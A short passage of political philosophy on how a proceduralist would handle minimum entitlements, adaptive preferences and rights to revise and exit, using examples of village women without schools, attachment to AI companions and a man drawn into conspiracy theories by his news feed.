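A proceduralist can support a minimum of schooling and safety, since people need both to take part as equals, but she will be less willing to include Leela's free afternoon. She will also worry about who interprets the minimum, because judges can be as wrong about people's lives as philosophers can. One compromise is to make it easier to add an entitlement than to remove one, which would protect the women if a majority had learned to do without schools. But it would also let a majority who had grown attached to AI companions add a right to them, which later generations would struggle to repeal.

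Rights to revise and exit let people correct such mistakes, including mistakes in the list. These rights work best when leaving is easy and people remember what they are missing. Bob, whose news feed led him to believe conspiracy theories, could leave it at any time but no longer wants to. The village can vote again next year, but if it has built the road, it will have no money for a school. It could first hire a teacher for one term, so that some of the women have tried a class before the vote on how to spend the rest.
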